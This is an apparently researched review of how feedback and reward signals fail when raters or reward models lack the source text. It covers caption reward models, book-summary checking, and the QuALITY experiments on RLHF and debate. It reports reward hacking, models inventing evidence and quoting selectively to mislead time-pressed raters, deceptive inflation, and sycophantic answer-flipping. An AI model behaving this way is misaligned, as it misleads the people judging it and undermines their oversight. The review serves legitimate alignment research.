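| Collection | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images |
|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 85.4% |
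| POVID | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| RLHF-V | 87.0% | 85.5% |

The text alone was nearly enough to predict which answer was better. In POVID, this was because its makers had created the bad answers by inserting errors into good ones, which often added descriptions irrelevant to the question that the reward model could learn to penalize. Length explains only part of the effect, because accuracy without images stayed high when the researchers balanced the answers' lengths.

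Even the RLHF-V corrections, which Yu and colleagues collected partly to avoid superficial cues, were mostly predictable without the picture. Some of the cues that made them predictable may be legitimate. Yu and colleagues found that models describing street scenes tend to mention people who aren't there, so a reward model could learn that such claims are often false. But it would then also penalize a caption that correctly mentions a person on the street.

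The shortcuts failed on unfamiliar data. Models trained on one collection averaged 91.4% accuracy on it but 68.1% on the other two. Reward models given the images scored 39.5 percentage points lower on examples where a text-only model chose wrongly than on the rest. Average accuracy on the other collections rose to 78.5% when training gave more weight to examples that the text-only model got wrong.

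A model in training can also earn reward without using the image. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) trained one model with images alone and another with the same images plus captions that contained the answers. The model with captions earned nearly the full accuracy reward, but when both had to work from images alone, its score had improved by only 0.12, compared with 0.32 for the other. A third model, trained with a gray canvas in place of each image, gained essentially nothing, although blind training had achieved much of the usual gain on a set of geometry problems. A high reward is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to use the source, unless the test removes other ways of getting the answer.

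Some developers now deliberately withhold the image from the judge. *CapRL* (2025) reports that models exploit automated judges' preference for long or short captions, and *CapRL++* (2026) extends the argument to video. *CapRL* instead has a language model answer questions about the image using only the caption. If the question is what color the frisbee is, a caption that mentions a "red frisbee" earns the reward. This works because the correct answers already contain information from the image. However, a false detail that no question covers may go unpenalized. *CCCaption* (2026) lists wordiness and severe hallucinations among the problems that reinforcement learning has brought to captioning.

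Others give the judge both the image and a reference caption. *VCap* (2026) instructs the judge to treat the image as the truth and the reference only as background, which should make it less likely to count a detail as an error just because the reference omits it. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), the judge lists the differences between the new caption and the reference, then checks each one against the image. The paper acknowledges that the judge may overlook details the reference leaves out, and that a model could still raise its reward by repeating safe details or hedging.

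## Summaries of whole books

Raters can take days to check the summary of a novel, while they can check a caption of even a crowded photograph in minutes. They can read the book, and most statements in the summary are plainly true or false, so the main obstacle is time. Much of the research on book summaries is about how to shorten the process.

### Splitting the book

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize whole books. These models could process only 2,048 tokens at once, or about 1,500 words, and the training books averaged over 100,000 words. A program therefore cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens, and the model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined 10 to 13 of these summaries at a time for the model to summarize again, and repeated this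 until one summary covered the whole book, usually after four rounds. The model also received summaries of the preceding text so that later passages made sense.

Each step is a short summarization task that a person can rate in minutes, so the researchers could train on raters' comparisons much as they had with Reddit posts. They told raters to judge each summary only against the text the model had summarized. In the first round that text was a passage from the book, and in later rounds it was the model's own earlier summaries, which raters had to treat as true.

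Splitting the work into smaller tasks saved a lot of time. Raters took over 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarize it, more than 50 times as long as one split task. Wu and colleagues estimated that in the time needed for 100,000 split tasks, raters could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

That ratio assumes that someone reads a whole book to produce a single piece of training data. Someone who has read a novel could compare many summaries of it, which would reduce the reading time per comparison. Wu and colleagues did this with short passages. Reading a passage took 2.5 minutes and comparing two summaries took 1.5, but when raters made three comparisons per passage, each comparison took 1.8 minutes, including its share of the reading time. With whole books, they found it hard to get several distinct summaries from the same contractor, though comparing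 several should be easier than writing them.

People still had to read the books to judge the finished summaries. The researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. Two raters read each book, wrote their own summaries, and scored the models' summaries and each other's. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better, so their preferences were not noticeably less consistent than those of people rating short summaries, despite the length of the books. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than the human ones.

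At one point, training also led the model to strongly favor summaries that began by saying that some character "reflects". To counter this, the researchers started each new round of reinforcement learning from a model trained only by imitation.

### How the whole can be wrong when every step passes

The whole-book summaries scored well below summaries from any single step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from one round to the next. If each round keeps a claim correct 95% of the time and later rounds never repair a mistake, the claim is correct after four rounds with probability $0.95^4 \approx 0.81$. More careful raters could reduce these errors, but even a perfect rater who sees only one step would miss some.

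In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the passage alone does not, and the model's summary said the person asked for "her hand in marriage". A rater who has only the passage has little reason to object. In the next round, the rater checks the new summary against one that already mentions a marriage proposal, and the new summary reports that proposal correctly. The mistake may even make the claim more likely to stay in later summaries, because a marriage proposal is the sort of event a good summary keeps, while a request for a dance would probably drop out after a round or two.

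The instructions were to mark doubtful readings with a note such as "[maybe]", but that only helps if someone notices a second reading.

Omissions can go undetected in the same way. A novel may show love or resentment building up through dozens of small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. Each rater is right to approve a summary that leaves them out, but the final summary then misses the book's main theme. In a mystery, the importance of a detail from an early chapter may become clear only at the end. Training did not correct this, because each step was rewarded separately, with no extra reward for keeping a detail from an early passage that a later round would need.

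Raters' most frequent and serious complaint was that the model confused characters. In a summary of the novel *In an Instant* that scored 2 out of 7, a girl named Mo dies in a crash and later notices her mother standing alone at a wedding. Someone who hasn't read the book can see that this is odd but can't tell what the mistake is. According to a rater who had read it, the girl who dies is Finn, who watches over her family as a ghost, and Mo is her best friend, who survives.

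Raters also agreed with each other less often when the summaries they had to treat as the truth were less coherent. This may be one reason why training on all the rounds worked no better than training on only the opening section of each book. Wu and colleagues would have liked to let raters check the original text, but the models' short memory and the extra work for raters ruled it out. Checking would help more with a contradiction like Mo's than with the marriage proposal, because a rater has to suspect a mistake before looking for it.

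### Hiring people who have already read the book

For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) used a freelancing site to recruit 14 people who had recently read new books for pleasure, which avoided paying anyone to read. The researchers bought copies of 26 of those books, nearly all of them novels. Five models summarized each book using a version of the splitting method, and GPT-4 broke the summaries into 3,158 separate claims. The readers judged every claim, explained their verdicts and quoted evidence from searchable copies of the books.

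Using new books matters because a model may have learned a famous one in training. When Wu and colleagues changed the names in a Harry Potter book, their model still replaced "you-know-who" with Voldemort. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared two models' summaries of 25 well-known books, written from memory and from the full text. Having the text usually helped, but for some works, including *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*, the summaries from memory were often better. A correct summary of *Hamlet* is therefore weak evidence that a model can summarize a long text.

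Each reader earned $200 for checking five summaries of one book, or $40 per summary, and the whole project cost $5,200. The readers already knew the story, but checking still took them five or six minutes per claim and about 11 hours per book, nearly as long as OpenAI's raters had needed to read one. Hiring people who have already read the book may therefore save only about half of the total time for reading and checking.

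Zhang and colleagues found that people tend to pass a short summary if most of its sentences are right, which is an advantage of judging single claims instead of whole summaries. Even for the most accurate model, Claude 3 Opus, about 9% of claims were marked as something other than faithful, or roughly two per summary. At most five of the 130 summaries had no such claim.

For two of the books, Kim and colleagues found a second reader, who gave the same verdict on 91.3% of 115 claims. Since most claims were correct, much of this agreement could be chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

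$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.621, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 77% agreement.

Readers do better on statements written to be clear-cut. In *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024), readers of 67 novels wrote pairs of statements about them, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail. Other readers of the same books gave 148 of 152 statements (97.4%) the same label as the writers had. Claims from model-written summaries are often vaguer or only half true. One reader in Kim and colleagues' study could tell at once whether a claim about "the scars of colonialism" was right, but had trouble finding a quotation to prove it.

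Kim and colleagues analyzed 205 of the unfaithful claims. About 39% misdescribed a character's situation or a relationship, and 32% got an event wrong. Half of the claims could be refuted only by indirect reasoning. In one summary of *Yellowface*, Patricia, the mother of a dead writer, confronts June, who sold the writer's manuscript. The reader objected that "Patricia never confronts June". No single passage can show that something never happens, so a rater would have to know the whole book to be sure.

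Some mistakes came from material that isn't part of the story. A reader complained that one set of claims focused on themes of the digital age, although the story isn't set in the modern world. The likely cause was a mention of the author's social media accounts at the end of the book.

Checking claims one by one doesn't reveal what a summary leaves out, so the researchers also asked for general comments. Readers reported important omissions in 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and in 65% to 85% of the other models'. At least a fifth of Claude's summaries also gave too much weight to the ending.

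### Tracing a claim back through the summaries

Human checking costs $40 per summary, which is affordable for a test set but not for the many thousands of outputs that training requires. Kim and colleagues therefore tested models as checkers on 723 of the claims, 69 of which were unfaithful. They scored each checker by F1, which is high only if the checker flags most of the unfaithful claims and few of the faithful ones. Claude 3 Opus, given the entire book, scored 0.58 out of 1. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.39 with the entire book and 0.25 with the five passages that best matched the claim's wording.

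GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.26 even when given the quotations that human readers had chosen as evidence. A quotation that satisfies someone who knows the novel may mean little to anyone else, especially if it uses "he" instead of a name. On short texts, automated judges found nearly as many errors with only the three closest sentences as with the full source, but this method fails when the evidence is spread across a novel. In a sample of Karpinska and colleagues' pairs, 48% required reasoning over the whole book and only 12% could be settled from one or two sentences.

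*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses the intermediate summaries to trace a claim in the final summary back to the book. A language model checks the texts that the summarizing model used to write the final summary, picks out the sentences that support or contradict the claim, and gives a verdict. It then repeats the process with the texts behind those sentences until it reaches the book. If the final summary and the section summary below it both name the wrong murderer, but the chapter summaries name the right one, the error probably arose when the summarizing model combined the chapters.

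A program numbers every sentence in the book, and the checker can cite only numbers that exist, so it cannot make up a quotation. A person who doubts the verdict can read the few cited sentences instead of the whole novel.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested the method on 734 claims about 22 of the books that Kim and colleagues had used.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims it found | Share of its flags that were right |
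|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stopping after one failed check | 84.6% | 86.5% | 44.1% |
| VeriTrail, stopping after three in a row | 83.6% | 70.8% | 75.6% |
| Search for the 15 closest passages | 76.5% | 69.8% | 39.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the whole book | 60.8% | 31.2% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini with the whole book | 58.2% | 17.7% | 68.0% |

The fairest comparison is between tracing and the passage search, because both used GPT-4o. The two models that read the whole book were other models that are now old, so their poor results don't show that tracing would beat a current model with the full text.

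Tracing would probably not have caught the mistake about the marriage proposal. When a claim has support at one level, the method follows only the texts that support it. A checker would go from the final summary to the chapter summary and then to the ambiguous passage, where they could make the same mistake as the summarizer. Tracing also doesn't check for omissions, because it starts from claims in the summary.

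### Models that read the whole book

Models can now read a whole novel at once, and some are now fairly good at checking summaries of long fiction. *LongNovel* (2026) tests this with 600 summaries of Chinese and English fiction, half of them faulty. Some of the errors are models' own mistakes, and others were planted. The table gives the balanced accuracy of three commercial models at four source lengths.

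| Checker | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77% | 81% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5% | 81% | 83% | 83% |

The paper concludes that accuracy tends to fall as texts get longer, but DeepSeek-v4-flash's accuracy did not. It was tested on only 100 summaries at the greatest length, so its true accuracy there could be anywhere from about 75% to 90%. Judging from its published scores, it approved roughly one in six faulty summaries and rejected roughly one in six sound ones. None of the three checkers is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the best current ones probably do better.

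The answer key also has weaknesses. People summarized the Chinese novels a chapter or a few pages at a time, and a model condensed the results, much as in the 2021 method. A summary labeled as sound could therefore contain an error like the marriage proposal. Two annotators rechecked 204 of the test summaries and agreed on 90% of them, but they saw a faulty summary beside a sound one, and comparing two summaries is easier than judging one alone.

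Splitting the work can still make a weak checker do worse. *LongNovel* also tested matching each piece of a summary to the most similar part of the novel and passing the summary only if every piece passed. At the two greatest lengths, this lowered the older DeepSeek-v3's score from about 68% to chance level, apparently because each extra decision could produce a false alarm. GPT-5.2 scored about the same as before or slightly better.

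In 2021 a person had to judge each small step because neither the rater nor the model could take in the whole book. Now a model can do the routine checking by comparing every claim with the full text, and people who know the book can spend their time on the claims it flags and a sample of those it passes. The sample is essential if the checking model's verdicts are used as a reward, because training would favor whatever errors that model overlooks.

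People who haven't read a book can judge little about a summary except how well it reads, so replacing the checker with them would be risky. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, which covers five collections including very long documents, raters scored human summaries higher for faithfulness and informativeness but preferred summaries by GPT and Claude for coherence.

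## Questions about a long story, rewarded with and without the story

A long short story takes about fifteen minutes to read, which is more time than most raters get for a single answer. Researchers have used one collection of questions about such stories to test raters who had the story but little time, judges who never saw it, and models rewarded by a scorer that never saw it.

### Questions that defeat skimming

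*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) presents 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts, which average 5,159 tokens, or about 3,900 words. Most are stories, mainly science fiction, and the rest are magazine articles and other nonfiction. Freelance writers read a whole text and wrote ten questions about it, each with four possible answers.

At least three other people then answered each question after reading the entire text with no time limit. Five more had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, then 5 seconds to choose an answer. A question counted as hard if most of these five got it wrong, and about half of the questions were hard.

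One hard question is how a woman named Sara feels about a Chevrolet ad. The correct answer is that she regrets reacting to it before watching it to the end. A keyword search finds the ad in seconds, but a hurried reader could easily stop at her first reaction.

When three new readers with enough time answered a sample of the questions, their majority choice matched the answer key 93.5% of the time, and 89.1% on the hard questions. The answer key is therefore reliable enough to measure hurried raters against, which is rare for texts of this length.

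A model that saw only the questions and options chose correctly 43.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Some of the wrong options must therefore look wrong even to someone who hasn't read the story.

### Three minutes with the story

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used these questions to test whether RLHF makes a model better at answering or only better at winning approval. They reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model, a small and now obsolete version of Llama 2, had to choose one and write an argument for it. Before RLHF, it had learned to imitate existing answers and arguments.

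The researchers tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of answers to the same kind of question, which Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had collected for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type in any request, see answers from two models and pick the better one.

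To test the results, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had dismissed ten others during a training phase, especially people who simply agreed with the model. The raters had access to the question, both options, the model's argument and the whole text. They had three minutes to decide which option was right, enough time to read about a fifth of an average text at 250 words a minute. A correct answer earned them $3 instead of $1.50.

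| | Task-specific reward, before | After | General reward, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% | 58.5% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved | 41.0% | 65.1% | 46.7% | 70.2% |

Raters approved 6.0 percentage points more of the model's answers after it was trained on the task-specific reward, and 9.4 points more after it was trained on the general reward. The share of correct answers barely changed in either case. After the task-specific training, raters were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

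A little algebra shows how that happened. Let $w$ be the rise in approvals of wrong answers and $r$ the rise in approvals of right ones, both as percentages of all answers. If correctness didn't change at all, then

$$w + r = 6.0 \qquad w - r = 15.6$$

because every extra approval of a wrong answer adds an error and every extra approval of a right one removes an error. The solution is $w = 10.8$ and $r = -4.8$, so raters approved more wrong answers and also fewer right ones. Some of them may only have been in doubt, since Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as disapproval. For the general reward, $w$ is 8.4 and $r$ is 1.0, which means that nearly all of the new approvals went to wrong answers.

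Both versions of the model invented evidence or quoted selectively, but after training its wrong answers were more consistent and their flaws were harder to spot. Carelessness doesn't explain the raters' higher error rates, because they used the full three minutes both before and after training and didn't know which version they were judging. A few gullible people can't account for the averages either, since error rates rose for 71% of the individual raters in one comparison and 76% in the other.

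Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the model directly on the answer key, without a reward model. Its accuracy improved, and raters' false positive rate rose much less. Its arguments remained unconvincing, presumably because the reward didn't depend on them, and raters often chose "not sure".

The researchers found similar results in programming, where the training rewarded code that passed two simple tests and raters had ten minutes to judge a solution. The raters' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and their false positive rate from 29.6% to 47.9%.

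### A reward model that never saw the story

Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of a standard RLHF procedure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the experiment's code because they wanted to build on it. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that the trained models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. A rater who sees one argued answer at a time cannot notice this pattern.

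Looking for the cause, they found that most of the story was missing from the training. Neither reward model received any of it, and each scored the model's argument from only the question and the two options. Like the automated judges that graded answers without the source, each reward model could respond to how an argument sounded but could not check it against the story.

The model in training received only about the first 480 tokens of each story, less than a tenth of the average length, because the code cut off the rest. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not in about 86% to 88% of cases. GPT-4o can make mistakes about this, but it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when it had the full story.

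So the model usually lacked the information to find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check the answer it gave. Training could therefore teach the model little except how to argue persuasively. Even the gain from training on the answer key is ambiguous. If that run used the same cut stories, the model may have improved partly by learning which options tend to be right, as the model that saw only questions and options did.

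Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and made several changes at once. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens. They also had the model reason before it answered, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. (Over the training run itself, they report a rise from 36% to 70%.)

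To find out how much of this was due to the story, they kept the other changes and took the story away again.

| Model and instructions | Story in training | Accuracy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Missing or cut | About 52% to about 50% | Yes |
| Newer | Complete | 49% to 72% | No |
| Newer | Missing or cut | Stayed near 50% | No |
| Original | Complete | Not tested | Not tested |

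The two rows for the newer model differ only in whether the story was included, so the story accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. But the newer model did not reward hack even without the story, so changing the model and the instructions was enough to stop it. The summary by Chandna and colleagues attributes the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, which their test doesn't support. The missing story may have been necessary for the reward hacking, but it wasn't sufficient. The researchers didn't test whether the new model or the new instructions made the difference, partly because each run used eight expensive processors for about three days.

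They also counted a result as reward hacking only if the reward rose while accuracy fell. A model that can't know the answer starts near 50% accuracy, so its accuracy has little room to fall. The definition would exclude a rise in reward with flat accuracy, although Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose while accuracy stayed flat. Nobody showed the newer model's answers to people, so we don't know whether the answers were more misleading than before.

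Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the training with the task-specific reward model or the programming training. They examined the code for the programming training and found that it cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, a milder version of the same fault. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they think the experiment exaggerates the effect.

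Chandna and colleagues report that the original team regards the limited information as part of the design, because a reward model without the article imitates real raters who have too little time to check a long article for every answer. The team also points out that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short, that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that nobody prompted or trained the model to deceive.

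The reply is reasonable for the reward model, since developers do sometimes train on ratings from people who never opened the source. It is less convincing for the model being trained, because a rater's lack of time is no reason to hide the story from the model that has to answer. Chandna and colleagues also object that the paper never mentions these choices, although a list of training inputs in its appendix does leave out the story. Readers would have taken "standard" to mean that the model could have learned to answer correctly.

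Although the training was unusual, people given the whole text and three minutes did approve more wrong answers after it. The experiment is decent evidence that a reward given without the source can produce answers that mislead people who have the source but too little time to read it. It is much weaker evidence about RLHF in which the reward model is given the source.

### Judges with debaters and verified quotes

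Wen left out the story, explaining that the human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment hadn't had it either. But those judges had two kinds of help that the reward model lacked.

Khan and colleagues used hard QuALITY questions about science fiction stories, again with two options each. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo that could read the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds, using at most 900 words in total. The judge read the debate but not the story, then chose an answer. In a comparison condition, the judge questioned a single adviser, which had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

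Debaters and advisers could quote from the story. A program compared each quotation with the text and marked it as verified only if it matched word for word. Judges were told to trust only verified quotations.

| What the judge had | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The story | About 89% | 92.5% |

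The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer. The 89% for people with the story comes from Pang and colleagues' readers, and Khan and colleagues expect that people would do better on their selection of questions. One way to summarize such results is to ask how much of the gap between knowing nothing and having the story a method closes:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{accuracy with help} - \text{accuracy without help}}{\text{accuracy with the story} - \text{accuracy without help}}$$

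With the GPT-4-Turbo judge, debate closed 63% of the gap (28 of 44.5 points), and the single adviser closed 13%. With people as judges, debate closed nearly the whole gap, though that share would be smaller if their accuracy with the story were higher than 89%.

These judges couldn't see the story, but verification told them that certain quoted sentences really were in it, so they could check a small part of each argument. Khan and colleagues tested how much this mattered by removing parts of the arguments and having GPT-4-Turbo judge what was left. Removing the quotations lowered its accuracy, because the debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. Accuracy was higher with the quotations alone than with the full arguments, so the debaters' own words on balance helped the wrong side. The researchers kept those words because people find bare quotations hard to follow.

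A verified quotation can still mislead. A debater might quote a character who is lying, or stop just before the sentence that changes the meaning. The opponent can respond by quoting that sentence. With a single adviser there is no opponent, so the judge has to think of the right question. This is probably why people did 10 points worse with an adviser, even though its quotations were verified too. Khan and colleagues read through the human judges' mistakes and found that judges with an adviser had most often failed to draw out the key quotations. In the debates, the usual problem was that the debater with the right answer had chosen weak quotations.

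The difference grows when models optimize for approval. Khan and colleagues had a model write up to 32 versions of each argument and used another model, which hadn't seen the story, to pick the most persuasive one. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because persuasion helped the right side more than the wrong side, but more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate. Wen and colleagues' training was closer to the adviser setup, since one model gave one argument to a scorer that didn't have the story. That scorer also couldn't verify quotations, so an invented one could score as high as a real one.

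The two human studies can be roughly compared. Wen and colleagues' raters, who had the text for three minutes, were right about 57% to 59% of the time when judging answers from the model before RLHF. That is slightly below the 60% that Khan and colleagues' judges achieved with only the question and options. Reading a 900-word debate, which takes less than four minutes, raised those judges' accuracy to 88%. Some of their advantage over Wen's raters has nothing to do with debate, because they had practiced for weeks, the debaters were much stronger models than Llama 2, and the questions were different. Even so, reading a few well-chosen passages seems to have helped more than spending a few minutes with the whole text.

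Judges' confidence was also a fairly good guide to their accuracy. Accuracy rose to 94% in the debates where the judge was at least 75% confident, which covered 65% of the questions. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference.

This success depends on debaters being able to quote the story. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that, without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer is right, and the judge couldn't tell. Their stories were also short enough that a few quotations could settle most questions. The paper leaves open how well the method would work when the evidence is a whole scientific literature, or something a model has learned but can't cite.

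### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Both the reward model in Wen and colleagues' training and the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment had to score arguments about a story they hadn't seen. The theory by Lang and colleagues covers both cases. Since a rater can be too generous or too harsh, it measures two errors in how good a course of events looks, $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$, compared with its true value, $G(s)$. They are the overestimation error and the underestimation error:

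$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big) \qquad E^-(s) = \max\big(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big)$$

Let $J$ be the average of $G$ over everything a model does, $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, and $\bar{E}^+$ and $\bar{E}^-$ the averages of the two errors. The best possible model has the highest $J$, but RLHF favors the one with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. Compared with the best model, the trained one can fail in two ways:

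- **Deceptive inflation:** $\bar{E}^+$ is higher and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher. Raters overestimate the model more, and it looks better overall.
- **Overjustification:** $\bar{E}^-$ is lower and $J$ is lower. Raters underestimate the model less, but it does worse work.

Overjustification can be harmful even though it corrects a false impression. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who has one hour a week with an adviser. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan what comes next. Spending the whole hour on the past week would give the adviser a fuller picture but leave no time for planning.

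An invented example with questions about a story shows both failures. A right answer earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 10, and "I can't tell from the text" earns 2. The rater can't see the story.

For some questions, the model can output either an admission that it has no answer or a guess with invented evidence. Half of its guesses are right, so guessing is worth 0 on average. But the rater believes that 90% of answers with such evidence are right, so each guess looks worth $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 10 = 8$. Right guesses therefore look 2 points worse than they are, and wrong ones look 18 points better. Averaged over all guesses, the rater's underestimates come to 1 point and the overestimates to 9.

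On other questions the model has the right answer. If it answers briefly, the rater thinks the answer has a 60% chance of being right and values it at only 2 points. If it adds two pages of verified quotations, the rater has no doubts, but reading them takes time worth 3 points, so the answer's actual value and the rater's estimate are both 7 points.

| What the model does | True value | How it looks | $\bar{E}^+$ | $\bar{E}^-$ |
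|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know, admits it | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Doesn't know, invents evidence | 0 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Knows, answers briefly | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Knows, adds two pages of quotations | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The best model would admit ignorance when it doesn't know the answer and answer briefly when it does. RLHF favors whatever looks better to the rater, so it produces a model that invents evidence (deceptive inflation) and adds too many quotations to correct answers (overjustification). If half of the questions are of each kind, the true average falls from 6 to 3.5, while the average the rater sees rises from 2 to 7.5. Verifying quotations prevents invented evidence, but it doesn't stop a model from supplying too many quotations. A word limit, like the 900 words in Khan and colleagues' debates, helps with that.

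When the trained model falls short of the best one, at least one of the two failures must occur, because overestimation adds to how good a model looks and underestimation subtracts from it:

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

The trained model has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best model. The difference $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$ must therefore be larger, so either overestimation rose, underestimation fell, or both. In the example, the difference goes from $0 - 4$ to $4.5 - 0.5$. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

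The theory describes where unlimited training would lead, but a real training run may stop well short of that. This is one possible reason why Chandna and colleagues' newer model didn't start reward hacking when they withheld the story, even though the incentive was still there.

The size of the incentive to invent evidence depends on what raters believe. If $p$ is the share of answers with evidence that the rater thinks are right, inventing evidence looks better to the rater than admitting ignorance only when $10p - 10(1 - p) > 2$, that is, when $p$ is above 60%. A rater who had learned that half of these answers are wrong would prefer an answer that admits ignorance. Lang and colleagues show that a rater who knew exactly how the model behaves, and reasoned perfectly, would on average judge it correctly without observing anything. Real raters could come closer to this if someone regularly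 told them which of their past verdicts were wrong.

Developers could also correct for raters' beliefs during training. In four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF went wrong, Lang and colleagues built the rater's exact beliefs into the training, and the model learned the best behavior in three of them. They attributed one of those three successes to luck. In the case that failed, an installation that could have hidden its errors looked the same to the rater as one that couldn't, so no amount of feedback could distinguish them.

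They also mention combining many quick ratings from people who see only part of what happened with a few slower ones from people who see all of it. For a QuALITY story, a slower rating would take about fifteen minutes of reading.

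## Factual answers and advice with no source at hand

Many people ask chatbots questions without supplying a document. Someone might ask whether sugar makes children hyperactive, or whether to apologize to a friend after an argument. To check the answer to the first question, a rater would have to find a source and decide whether to trust it, while no source can settle the second. Raters of ordinary chatbot answers often have only the question, the answer and what they already know, whereas the judges in Khan and colleagues' debates also had verified quotations.

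### A confident tone

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how an answer's tone affects the errors raters notice. They had five language models, all now obsolete, write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The models wrote some answers under a hidden instruction to sound cautious and unsure, and others under one to sound authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers checked a smaller set themselves to estimate the true error rates.

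| Share of answers with an error | Marked by crowd workers | Marked by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error, cautious answers | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Factual error, no instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Factual error, assertive answers | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Conflict with the request, cautious answers | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Conflict with the request, no instruction about tone | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Conflict with the request, assertive answers | 2.6% | 19.3% |

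The assertive answers had the most errors, but crowd workers noticed the fewest in them. In cautious answers, crowd workers marked factual errors more than half as often as the researchers did, but in assertive answers they did so less than a tenth as often. The exact ratios are uncertain because the researchers' percentages correspond to only 14 errors in 57 assertive answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones. The cautious answers probably had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The table leaves out refusals, which the cautious instruction raised from 3.5% to 24%.

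The crowd workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but many evidently didn't. More surprisingly, they also missed conflicts with the request, even though it was on the screen and included the whole article when the task was a summary. A confident tone can therefore hide errors even when the source is in view, at least from crowd workers.

Part of the reason may be that raters let their general impression of an answer affect all their ratings of it. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that belonged to a different request. Crowd workers rightly marked it as irrelevant but also as less factual, although its facts had not changed.

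Assertiveness and overall quality ratings were strongly correlated (0.68), but this doesn't prove that tone raises ratings, since good answers may also sound more assertive. Refusing a request lowered the overall score far more than a factual error did, so training a model on such scores would discourage refusals much more than factual errors. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model with similar quality ratings. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models sound more assertive, because the two models also differed in other ways.

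### Agreeing with the user

An answer can also win approval by agreeing with an opinion the user has already expressed. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophancy only when the answer should have corrected or challenged the user.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. In one example, ChatGPT correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it apologized and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions after this challenge. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The assistants also praised an argument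 more if the user claimed to like it. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, they often repeated the mistake even though they could identify the real poet.

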